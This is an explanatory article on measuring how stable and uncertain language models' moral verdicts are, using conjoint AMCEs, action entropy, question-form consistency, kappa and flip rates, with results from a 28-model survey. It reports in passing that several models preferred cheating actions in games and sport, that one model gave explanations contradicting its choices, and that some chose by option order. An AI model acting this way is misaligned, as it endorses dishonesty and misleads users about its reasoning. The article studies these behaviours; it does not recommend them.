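# When is a language model's moral choice stable enough to explain? Consistency, uncertainty and feature attribution

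## What does it mean to ask which features drive a model's moral choice?

A large language model is a program that takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Users ask these models for moral advice, and researchers give them moral dilemmas to find out what their answers depend on. A dilemma's features are the properties that an experimenter can vary, such as how many people could be harmed, how old they are, whether they consented and whether anyone broke the law. Feature attribution means estimating how much each feature changes the verdict, which is the option the model chooses.

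Marketing researchers introduced this method, conjoint analysis, in the early 1970s to learn which properties of a product sway buyers. Respondents choose between profiles whose attributes vary, and the analyst estimates from their choices how much each attribute influenced them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, applied it to moral choices on a large scale. Their online game collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and varied nine factors, including number, age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, then gave written versions of the same dilemmas to four models. GPT-4, for example, favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller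 ones and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

Moving the method from people to models raises a difficulty, because the same model can answer the same dilemma differently a minute later.

### From a distribution over texts to a verdict

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over texts. To sample a text from this distribution, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, computes new probabilities and repeats.

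A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model first assigns each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ. At temperature *T*, in the formula that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose that a reply consists of a single digit, "1" or "2", with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At *T* = 1, which leaves the model's learned distribution unmodified, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes, the model answers "1" in 73% of draws. With the same scores, the share rises to 88% at *T* = 0.5, falls to 62% at *T* = 2, and approaches 100% as *T* approaches 0. A researcher sampling at *T* = 0.1 would see the model answer "1" almost every time, while another sampling at *T* = 2 would see it answer "2" in 38% of draws. This is a good reason to follow the advice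 in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) to report the sampling settings along with the model and the prompt.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which in theory removes chance altogether, but some variation remains in practice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, though distinct outputs may give the same verdict in different words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces much of this variation to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding errors shift the scores slightly, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose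 probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to such effects, so an evenly balanced choice is more exposed to them than a lopsided one.

A model's distribution over texts differs from its distribution over verdicts because different texts can express the same verdict. "Option 1", "I would save the first group" and a paragraph ending in the same recommendation all express one choice. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore add up the probabilities of all texts that express a preference for the same action. The result is the verdict distribution, which is the probability with which the model gives each possible verdict on one prompt. Nobody can list all possible replies, so they estimate this distribution by drawing a number of replies at temperature 1, using a fixed rule to assign each reply to an action, and calculating each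 action's share of the replies. If 14 of 20 replies favour the first group, the estimate for that group is 0.7.

### A rescue dilemma and its AMCEs

In one example dilemma, a rescue boat can reach only one of two groups before the tide comes in. Each group has either one person or five, its members are either young or old, and they were either on the beach lawfully or had ignored an order closing it. The experimenter sets all three features at random for each group, and the model must answer "Option 1" or "Option 2". The table shows an imaginary model's answers to eight such dilemmas, chosen so that every value of every feature appears equally often.

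| Dilemma | Option 1 | Option 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five young, lawful | one old, unlawful | Option 1 |
| 2 | five young, unlawful | one old, lawful | Option 1 |
| 3 | five old, lawful | one young, lawful | Option 1 |
| 4 | five old, unlawful | five young, unlawful | Option 2 |
| 5 | one young, lawful | five old, unlawful | Option 2 |
| 6 | one young, unlawful | five old, lawful | Option 2 |
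| 7 | one old, lawful | five young, lawful | Option 2 |
| 8 | one old, unlawful | one young, unlawful | Option 2 |

The usual summary of such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the average change in the probability that a respondent chooses a profile when one feature of the profile changes and all the others vary at random. They explain it through a calculation that nobody could carry out on a human being. In the boat example, we would find the probability that the model saves a group of five, then the probability that it saves a group of one with the same age and lawfulness and the same rival group, and take the difference. We would repeat this for every combination of the other features and average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

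Randomisation makes the long calculation unnecessary. On average, groups of five and groups of one are paired with the same alternatives and have the same mix of ages and conduct, so a difference in how often the model saves them must come from group size. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) restates the result that, when the experimenter randomises the features independently, the AMCE equals the choice rate of profiles with the feature value of interest minus that of profiles with the reference value.

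The model saves seven of the eight groups of five in the table and one of the eight lone people, so the AMCE of number is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. It saves five of the eight young groups and three of the eight old ones, so the AMCE of youth is 0.25. It saves four of the eight lawful groups and four of the eight unlawful ones, so the AMCE of lawfulness is 0. These figures fit the rule that produced the verdicts, which is to save the larger group and, if the groups are equal in size, the younger one.

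These effects also depend on the mix of dilemmas. Only two of the eight rows set groups of equal size against each other. If all 64 possible pairings came up equally often, half would have groups of equal size, and the same rule (with a coin toss for groups alike in size and age) would yield an AMCE of 0.50 for number. Hainmueller and colleagues state explicitly that the AMCE depends on the distribution from which the experimenter draws the features. An effect of 0.75 for number is therefore specific to a particular population of dilemmas, and comparing studies that used different populations takes some care.

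An AMCE describes a model's behaviour by relating what went into the prompt to what came out. Hainmueller and colleagues call their approach "agnostic" about how respondents reach their decisions, and the same holds when the respondent is a model. Feature attribution as discussed here does not involve tracing internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. That is a separate line of research. Feature attribution also does not rely on the reasons a model gives. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2, a Google model, why it had chosen to save less fit people over athletes, many replies cited the smaller number of deaths, even though both groups were the same size.

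### What an attribution takes for granted

Suppose a model gives one verdict when one person is in the water and a different verdict when five are. The number of people made the difference only if the verdict would not have changed with the number held fixed. If the verdict sometimes changes anyway, a change that coincides with a change in number does not show that the number mattered in that dilemma. Attributing a verdict to a feature therefore requires that the model repeat the verdict when nothing relevant has changed, or at least give it with the same probability.

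Hainmueller and colleagues first assume the stronger requirement, that a respondent who sees two choice tasks with identical profiles chooses the same profile in both. Their second assumption is that the order of the profiles makes no difference. A researcher can test both assumptions directly on a language model by sending the same prompt a hundred times and then sending it with the options swapped. An ordinary conjoint study does not include those repeats. Takemoto's totals correspond to one answer per scenario, at each model's default settings, with unclear answers left out. The averages are precise because there are up to 50,000 scenarios per model, but the data cannot show whether a model would give the same verdict on any given dilemma a second time.

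Two more imaginary models show why the AMCE alone is not enough. The first always answers "Option 1", whatever the options contain. In the table it saves four groups of five and four lone people, four young groups and four old, four lawful and four unlawful, so every AMCE is exactly 0. The second chooses by tossing a coin. Its AMCEs are 0 on average, but a single run of eight dilemmas will often give other values. If four of the six dilemmas with unequal groups happen to go to the larger group, the estimate for number is 0.25 purely by chance.

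Both models get a zero for the effect of age, number and lawfulness, but for opposite reasons. The first-option model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, and its choice depends entirely on the order of the options, which the experimenter did not count as a feature. If the two groups are swapped, it always saves the other one. The coin-tossing model's choice doesn't depend on anything in the prompt, so two runs agree half the time, whether or not the options are swapped between them. A researcher who reported only that "age, number and lawfulness have no effect" would be right about both models, but would miss that one chooses by order and the other at random.

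A feature can have an AMCE of zero even when a model's choices depend heavily on it. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, point out that an AMCE close to zero shows only that the marginal effect is weak, because effects in opposite directions cancel in the average. A model might favor the young among people who obeyed the closure order and the old among people who ignored it. Age would then decide many verdicts but have an AMCE of 0. Ham and colleagues propose testing whether a feature matters in any way, and they extend the test to check whether profile order affects the choice.

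A model that always picks the first option or tosses a coin is an exaggeration, but real models do seem to ignore the details of a case at times. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed AMCEs for moral stories taken from psychology papers and read some of the models' explanations. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 seemed to choose the same action regardless of a story's circumstances, though the researchers note that this observation rests on a limited set of examples.

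### Where a changed verdict can come from

Suppose a model saves the five old people in dilemma 5 on Monday and the one young person on Tuesday. At least five things could have caused the change, and they call for different responses.

Sampling is the simplest source of variation between replies. The two replies came from the same prompt, model and settings, so they were two draws from one verdict distribution. More draws will give a more precise estimate of that distribution but will not reduce its spread.

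A model's verdict may change because the form of the question changed. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the options. A model's verdict distribution can differ between these forms even though they have the same meaning. Drawing more answers from one form cannot reveal this, because a model might give the same verdict in a hundred draws from that form and the opposite verdict in a hundred draws from another.

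Changing the protocol means changing the task set-up around the scenario, which goes further than changing the wording. The set-up includes where the instructions appear, whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation, and whether it must pick an option or may answer freely. Nie and colleagues found that switching between prompting methods changed some of a model's feature effects considerably and others very little. Some of their prompts opened with a persona, and on the moral stories, agreement with people differed by about 18.6 percentage points between the most and least human-like personas. Personas are a borderline case because telling a model to answer as a consequentialist arguably changes the question, and a different verdict is then not a sign of instability.

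An attribution applies to a particular dated version of a model, because companies often replace their models and sometimes keep the product's name. On a causal task in the same study, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had tendencies similar to people's about which kind of broken norm counts as a cause, while its successor, text-davinci-003, leaned strongly the other way. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) focuses on such comparisons, computing AMCEs across model versions and architectures.

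Finally, the case may be hard. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) models a person's choice in the self-driving-car dilemmas by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights on each side to get a value. The probability of swerving rises smoothly with the difference *U* between the two values, as 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*)), and is 0.5 when they are equal. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's probability was near 0.5, which suggests that they had trouble deciding.

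With only two possible answers, the temperature formula reduces to the same curve, with the difference between the two scores divided by *T* in place of *U*. A language model's answers can therefore split evenly either because the considerations on each side balance or because none of them affects the choice. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, is the same either way. Changing the dilemma can distinguish the two explanations. If there are twenty old people in the water instead of five, a model that was weighing number against age should shift towards the larger group, while a model that was choosing at random will still split evenly.

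## How are the stability and uncertainty of a moral choice measured?

A model's answers can split evenly because of the dilemma or because of how the question is asked. Scherrer and colleagues devised measures that separate these two causes. The definitions of action likelihood, action entropy, QF-C and QF-E below come from their paper.

### From one wording to several

The action likelihood of an action *a* in scenario *x* is its share of the verdict distribution:

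p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all texts s that express a preference for a.

The entropy of that distribution is the action entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(a | x) log₂ p(a | x), summed over the actions.

With two actions, H is 0 bits for a model that always makes the same choice and 1 bit for an even split. Entropy changes quickly near 0 bits and slowly near an even split, so a modest leaning has almost the same entropy as no leaning. A 95:5 split has an entropy of 0.29 bits, an 80:20 split 0.72 and a 60:40 split 0.97. Scherrer and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm, but they interpret an entropy of 0.7 as a split of roughly 80:20, which is correct only in base 2. With natural logarithms, even a 50:50 split has an entropy of just 0.69.

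Of the three templates behind their six question forms, one labels the actions A and B and asks for a letter, another asks the model to repeat its preferred action word for word, and the last asks whether it prefers one action to the other, yes or no. The marginal action likelihood is the average of the action likelihoods over the forms *z*, where the researcher gives each form a weight *w*:

p̄(a) = Σ w(z) p(a | z), summed over the question forms.

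The entropy of this average is the marginal action entropy, which measures how uncertain the verdict is when the question form is chosen at random. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead reports a "marginal action entropy" over repeated answers to the same prompt, which is action entropy under the original definitions. A low value of this second measure is not evidence that the verdict would stay the same if the question were reworded.

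### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The average question-form-specific action entropy, or QF-E, is the mean of a model's entropies in the individual forms. With *n* equally weighted forms,

QF-E = (1/n) Σ H(z).

Question-form consistency, or QF-C, depends on how far the verdict distribution in each form lies from the average distribution p̄. Scherrer and colleagues measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

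KL(z) = Σ p(a | z) log₂ [p(a | z) / p̄(a)], summed over the actions,

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. They average it over the forms and subtract the result from 1:

QF-C = 1 − (1/n) Σ KL(z).

The average divergence in this formula is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Robin Sibson introduced in 1969.

A short derivation connects the measures. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

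KL(z) = −H(z) − Σ p(a | z) log₂ p̄(a).

Averaging over the forms turns −H(z) into −QF-E. In the other term, log₂ p̄(a) is the same for every form, so the averaging affects only p(a | z), whose mean is p̄(a). The term therefore becomes −Σ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a), which is the marginal entropy. Since the average of KL(z) is 1 − QF-C, it follows that

marginal entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

The total uncertainty is thus the uncertainty within a typical form plus that due to differences between forms. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proves the same identity for contexts and the words that follow them, and shows that the difference between the two entropies is a mutual information. For verdicts, this mutual information is 1 − QF-C, the number of bits by which knowing the question form reduces the uncertainty about the verdict.

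The table applies the identity to four imaginary models, each asked about one two-option dilemma in six forms.

| Share of answers choosing action 1 | Marginal share | Marginal entropy | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in all six forms | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% in three forms, 0% in three | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% in three forms, 20% in three | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
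| 100% in five forms, 0% in one | 83% | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The models in the first two rows have the same 50:50 marginal, but only the first looks undecided, because its answers are split on every form. The second always gives the same answer to a given form, and its split appears only in the pooled results. A model that always picks the option listed first would produce this pattern, since each action comes first in three of the six forms.

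Even there the resemblance may mislead, because a model that chose at random would have the same scores. Scherrer and colleagues include such a model on their chart, where it has high uncertainty and high consistency. They take a high QF-E to suggest that a question is ambiguous to the model, but checking this requires changing the dilemma, as in the example of the twenty old people in the water.

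The lower rows show that QF-C does not track whether the preferred action changes. In the third row, the model prefers one action on three forms and the other action on the other three, yet QF-C is 0.72. In the fourth row, the model prefers the same action on five of the six forms, but QF-C is only 0.35 because the model chooses the other action with complete certainty on the sixth. Scherrer and colleagues use 0.6 as the threshold for consistency when comparing models. Applied to a single dilemma, that threshold would count the third row as consistent and the fourth as inconsistent. The six shares are therefore worth checking before relying on QF-C.

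For option order alone, *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of dilemmas between humans and androids, uses a chi-square test instead. The test compares how often a model makes each choice under each order with the counts expected if order made no difference. Its statistic, χ², is used to calculate an effect size called Cramér's V, which is √(χ²/n) for two options, two orders and *n* answers in total. V is 0.6 if order accounts for the difference in the third row of the table, and 1 for a model that always picks the first option. V makes the reversal easier to see, but unlike QF-E it does not show how evenly the answers split within each order. Chance also pushes V above 0. A model that picks between the two options at random, with ten answers per order, typically has a V of about 0.2.

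Averaging entropy over scenarios hides further differences. A mean of 0.7 bits could come from a model that splits its choices 80:20 on nearly every dilemma, or from one that splits evenly on 70% of dilemmas and always makes the same choice on each of the rest. A feature attribution would mean something quite different for these two models.

The scale of QF-C also assumes two options. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithm has base 2. With two options, this range holds for any number of question forms. But if three forms yielded three different verdicts, the divergence would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and QF-C would be about −0.58. Related measures use different scales. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang,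 2024) compares each distribution with the one closest to all of them on average, and a complete reversal between two options scores about 0.46. On the scale of Scherrer and colleagues, the same reversal makes 1 − QF-C equal to 1.

### Simpler measures

The most direct check is to run the same prompt again. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They ran each original post three times and measured test–retest agreement, the share of posts for which all three verdicts matched. It was 96.1% for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. The equivalent measure for people is called intra-respondent reliability.

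Agreement depends on how many runs must match. With a true split of 80:20, two runs agree 68% of the time and all three of three runs agree 52% of the time, so two-run and three-run figures from different studies are not comparable. Repeating the same prompt also doesn't detect sensitivity to wording or option order, so a model that always chooses the first option gets a perfect score. At temperature 0, a model that splits 55:45 at temperature 1 will also repeat its answer nearly every time, and its agreement score will look like that of a model that gives the same answer every time at temperature 1.

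Normalised entropy divides the entropy by its maximum, log K, where K is the number of verdict categories, so it lies between 0 and 1 however many categories there are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five categories: narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, and no verdict given. Mean normalised entropy over 200 disputes, with 15 answers to each, was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

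These values look small partly because there are five categories. An even split between two of them has a normalised entropy of only 0.43, whereas the same split in a two-option study has a value of 1. The sampling temperature of 0.4 also lowers the values. If a single token decides the verdict, a split of 80:20 at temperature 1 becomes 97:3 at 0.4. Entropy also doesn't reflect which categories the verdicts fall into. An even split between "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault" has the same score as an even split between blaming the narrator and blaming the other party, even though both verdicts in the first case clear the narrator.

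A flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is altered in a specified way. Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, so the flip rate should be compared with a noise floor, the rate of change between identical runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure this floor as the share of disputes on which three identical runs don't all give the same verdict, which is 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. A flip rate of 8% would therefore be well above the floor for GPT-4.1 but well below it for DeepSeek V3.

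Their comparison is a stricter test than it may seem, because they count a flip whenever the verdict on the altered text differs from the most common verdict in the three original runs. Take a two-option dilemma on which a model gives one verdict 90% of the time. Three identical runs fail to agree in 27% of cases, but a fourth identical run differs from the majority of the first three in only 12%. An alteration with no effect would therefore produce a flip rate of 12%, not 27%. A flip rate below the three-run floor may still include a real effect. Scoring a fourth run of the unaltered prompt the same way as the altered one would give a like-for-like floor.

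The choice of reference verdict can also create a false correlation between a dilemma's entropy and how often its verdict flips. This can happen when the same run is used as the reference and included in the entropy calculation. If that run happens to give a rare verdict, it raises the entropy and also makes later verdicts more likely to differ from the reference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoid this by computing entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counting flips against run 1.

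Raw agreement is easier to reach when one verdict is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ that would arise if two sets of verdicts had the same overall frequencies but were otherwise unrelated:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. When two people sorted models' free-form advice into the five blame categories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that they agreed on 66.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement on whether the response implicated the narrator, a simpler question, was 88.7%, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 21% with five categories and 53% with two. For ratings on an ordered scale, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Quantifying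 AI Psychology* to compare models' confidence that they "can" do something with their confidence in the reversed "cannot" statement, and found values near 0 for ChatGPT and Mistral-7b.

Kappa can be low when verdicts are lopsided, even if the model rarely changes them. If a model favours the first action in 95% of dilemmas in each of two runs, chance agreement is 90.5%. An observed agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of 0.37, although the model changed its verdict in only 6% of cases. Kappa is undefined for a model that gives the same answer to every dilemma, because the formula divides zero by zero. It makes sense to report kappa alongside raw agreement, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and scores decisiveness across identical runs separately from stability.

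### What a handful of answers can show

Scherrer and colleagues draw five answers per form for scenarios with a clear answer and ten for ambiguous ones. Samples this small can miss variation in the model's answers. If the true split on one form is 80:20, the probability is about 33% (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) that five answers all agree and about 11% that ten do. When all the answers agree, the estimated entropy is 0, although the true value is 0.72 bits.

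Five identical answers are weak evidence that a model's verdict is stable. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a probability of up to 45% that the model gives the other verdict next time. Ten identical answers lower that limit to 26%, and a hundred lower it to 3%.

The usual way to estimate entropy is to put the observed shares into the formula. *SENECA* (2026) calls this the plug-in estimator. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that theorists established decades ago that this estimator is biased downward, and found that it underestimated the entropy of language models' answers at practical sample sizes. The bias arises because the entropy curve gets steeper towards its ends, so a sample that is too lopsided lowers the estimate by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. For the 80:20 model, the estimates average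 0.55 bits with five answers and 0.64 with ten.

The same bias distorts the division between QF-E and QF-C. A model that chooses by coin toss has the same verdict distribution in all six forms, but five answers to one form will usually split differently from five answers to another, and these chance differences look like sensitivity to wording. With five answers per form, the estimated QF-E averages 0.83 and the estimated QF-C about 0.86, when both should be 1. With ten answers, the averages are about 0.92 and 0.94. Pooling all the forms gives a fairly accurate marginal entropy, but small samples shift some of it from within forms to between them. Shuffling the answers at random among the forms and recomputing QF-C shows how large this effect is in a given data set.

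*SENECA* also describes corrections for categories that have not yet appeared in the sample. The Good–Turing method estimates their total probability from the share of answers whose category occurred exactly once, and the Chao–Shen estimator uses that estimate to adjust the entropy. These corrections don't suit a forced choice, where the researcher already knows every possible category. Five unanimous answers contain no category that occurred once, so the estimate stays at 0 bits. When four answers agree and one differs, the Chao–Shen estimate is 1.14 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two options. The remedy in a forced choice is to draw more answers.

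Sampling is sometimes unnecessary. For their multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters directly from the models, which removes sampling error from the estimate. However, many commercial providers do not expose these probabilities, and the probability of a single letter is not useful for free-form replies.

### Which question forms, and with what weight

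The marginal action likelihood requires a weight for each question form. Ideally, the weights would match how often users use each form, but Scherrer and colleagues say that this distribution is hard to establish and leave the choice to the analyst. They weight all six forms equally and note that other weights can lead to different inferences.

The choice and weighting of templates can change the results considerably. Suppose a model always chooses action 1 when asked for a letter or a repetition, but splits evenly when asked a yes/no question about whether it prefers one action to the other. With equal weights on the three templates, the marginal share of action 1 is 83% and the marginal entropy is 0.65 bits. Dropping the yes/no template raises the share to 100% and lowers the entropy to 0, while giving that template half the total weight yields 75% and 0.81 bits. Because the same model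 can produce all three results, a report of QF-C or marginal entropy should include the forms and their weights. The identity above still holds with unequal weights if the researcher uses the same weights for the marginal, QF-E and the average divergence.

A low QF-C also doesn't show whether the template, the answer order or both affected the choice, since the six forms vary both. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also compute QF-C within each template, across only the two orders. Li and colleagues test the two kinds of variation separately, using the moral scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues. They vary the question type to create "parallel forms", a term from psychological testing for alternative versions of a test, and permute the answers to check what they call option position robustness.

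Researchers must judge how widely to vary the forms of a question. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that three handwritten English templates do not cover all the possible variations. Moore and colleagues compare answers across paraphrases, translations into four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions, with a separate score for each kind of change. A wider set carries a greater risk that two forms differ slightly in meaning. Moore and colleagues read 657 English cases on controversial topics and removed three paraphrases that subtly changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship, and the second was whether doing so is its *responsibility*. A model could reasonably answer these differently, but the difference would lower its consistency score.

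### Turning answers into verdicts

Every measure so far assumes that each answer expresses a verdict. Scherrer and colleagues assign answers to actions with a program that looks first for an exact match with the expected answer, then for common variations, and finally for matching word stems. They discourage refusals by telling the models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", but some answers still refuse or make no sense. They exclude these answers from the count, and if a form produces no valid answers, they enter a likelihood of 0.5 for each action.

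Both rules affect the scores. If nine of ten answers are refusals and one picks action 1, the estimated likelihood of action 1 is 100% and the entropy is 0, so a model that nearly always declines to answer looks certain. If all ten are refusals, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that refuses in every form has a QF-E of 1 and a QF-C of 1, the same as a model that is evenly divided. A model that always refuses in three forms and always picks action 1 in the others has a QF-E of 0.5 and a QF-C of 0.69. These scores suggest that the model is partly undecided and partly sensitive to wording, when it is only refusing selectively. Invalid answers were rare for most of the models that Scherrer and colleagues tested, but several models refused often enough in ambiguous scenarios for these rules to matter.

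Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead treat "no verdict" as a separate category, so a change from blame to abstention counts as a flip. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lets respondents express indecision by including a coin flip among the choices for allocating a kidney. A model that picks the coin flip every time has an entropy of 0, because it consistently declines to choose between the patients. Under Scherrer and colleagues' coding, a model that refused every time would have an entropy of 1 bit.

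Free-form advice may not fit any list of options. For such answers, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes semantic graph entropy, which doesn't require sorting the advice into categories. The method generates paraphrases of a moral question and collects a model's answers, along with the moral principles behind them ("rules of thumb"). It then builds a graph from their similarity in meaning and uses the graph's entropy to measure inconsistency. However, answers can vary in meaning without varying in verdict, since two answers can appeal to different principles and still recommend the same action. A researcher who wants to attribute verdicts to features therefore still needs a rule that turns each answer into a verdict.

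## Are models steadier when the right answer is clear?

Scherrer and colleagues developed these measures for MoralChoice, a survey with 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly better, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where neither is. In one of the clear scenarios, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate and hit them. In one of the ambiguous ones, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. A model whose answers reflect the content of the question should show almost no uncertainty about the driver and more about the mother.

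### Building the two sets

The scenarios draw on ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert described as the basis of common morality. Five forbid harm: killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving anyone of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust by forbidding people to deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and by requiring them to do their duty.

For the clear set, GPT-4 was told to make the right choice obvious and wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action followed a rule and the other broke it. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Three annotators from a data-labelling company then answered "Is action 1 clearly preferred over action 2?" for each scenario, and the researchers dropped those that the majority found ambiguous. All three gave the same answer about 90% of the time.

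The ambiguous set did not go through this check. The researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, ten per rule, and gave them five at a time to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as examples to imitate. They asked it for a story in which one action obeyed a rule, the other broke it, and some detail made breaking it more attractive. They reviewed about 2,000 drafts and kept 680. Annotators recorded which rules each action broke, but nobody asked them whether one action was clearly preferable, so the set's ambiguity depends on how the researchers constructed it and on their own review.

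Different models wrote the two sets, and the situation descriptions average 15 words in the clear set and 36 in the ambiguous one. Differences in how models answer them could therefore partly reflect length or style, not just ambiguity.

### What 28 models did in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models from seven companies in May and June 2023, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-4. Each model gave about 61,000 answers across the six question forms. Models gave five answers per form on the clear set instead of ten, which makes them look slightly steadier there than they are, but the bias is too small to make a near-even split look like near-certainty.

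In the clear scenarios, most models gave the commonsense action a high probability. The exceptions were often about sport or games. At least seven of the 28 models gave a probability of 75% or more to faking a foul in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, or taking a shortcut in a marathon. The open model BLOOMZ-7b1 strongly preferred the worse action in six of the 74 cheating scenarios but in none of the 53 involving killing. A model's choice can therefore be steady and still conflict with common sense. Only Anthropic's claude-instant-v1.1 and GPT-4, which had written the scenarios, consistently chose the better action.

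Six of the smallest models were much less certain than the rest on the clear set, as measured by marginal entropy, for one of two reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were fairly certain within each question form but changed their choice between forms. The researchers read the replies and found that both the order of the options and the template affected the choice. Google's flan-T5-small and the two smallest BLOOMZ models were consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

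In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were highly uncertain. Some of this uncertainty may come from refusals, because a form with no valid answers counts as an even split. Seven models were more decisive: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, claude-v1.3, claude-instant-v1.1, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model flan-T5-xl. Their marginal action entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which corresponds to roughly an 80:20 split.

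Scherrer and colleagues suspect that preference training made these models decisive. This training adjusts a model towards answers that human raters, or another model applying written principles, judge to be better. A comparison between two OpenAI models supports their idea. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 have the same estimated size, but only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and only it is in the decisive group. However, flan-T5-xl is also in the group, and its developers fine-tuned it only on academic tasks. Size could also explain the result, because flan-T5-xl was the largest flan-T5 model in the survey and the other decisive models were also large for their families. The survey has no pair of models known to differ only in preference training.

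The decisive models also tended to agree with each other. The researchers correlated the models' marginal action likelihoods across the ambiguous scenarios, using only models that were both certain and consistent. GPT-4, the two Claude models and PaLM 2 formed the closest cluster, with every pair correlated at 0.75 or higher. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, which was mostly open models. All four chose to refuse to assist in the mother's suicide, to restrict movement during a deadly epidemic, and to use deadly force to stop a prison break. But in a scenario about writing software that would put people out of work, GPT-4 strongly preferred one action and the other three strongly preferred the opposite.

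This agreement is good evidence that the four models were responding to the scenarios. Neither independent random choices nor a shared habit of obeying the rule in every scenario would produce it, because a correlation measures how two models' preferences vary together from one scenario to the next. The agreement does not show which features the models were responding to. The scenarios differ in many ways at once, so the survey cannot separate the effect of consent, for example, from that of legality.

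### What the thresholds mean

Scherrer and colleagues classify a model as certain if its average QF-E is below 0.7 and as consistent if its average QF-C is above 0.6. They do not derive the 0.6 threshold, and both values are best treated as conventions for describing groups of models.

A model can pass both tests and still have no overall preference. If it chooses one action 84% of the time in three forms and the other action 84% of the time in the remaining three, its QF-E and QF-C are both 0.63, but its pooled answers split 50:50.

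### Does wording matter more in hard cases?

The survey suggests that ambiguity mainly makes models more uncertain within each form. Their consistency across forms did not differ significantly between the clear and ambiguous sets.

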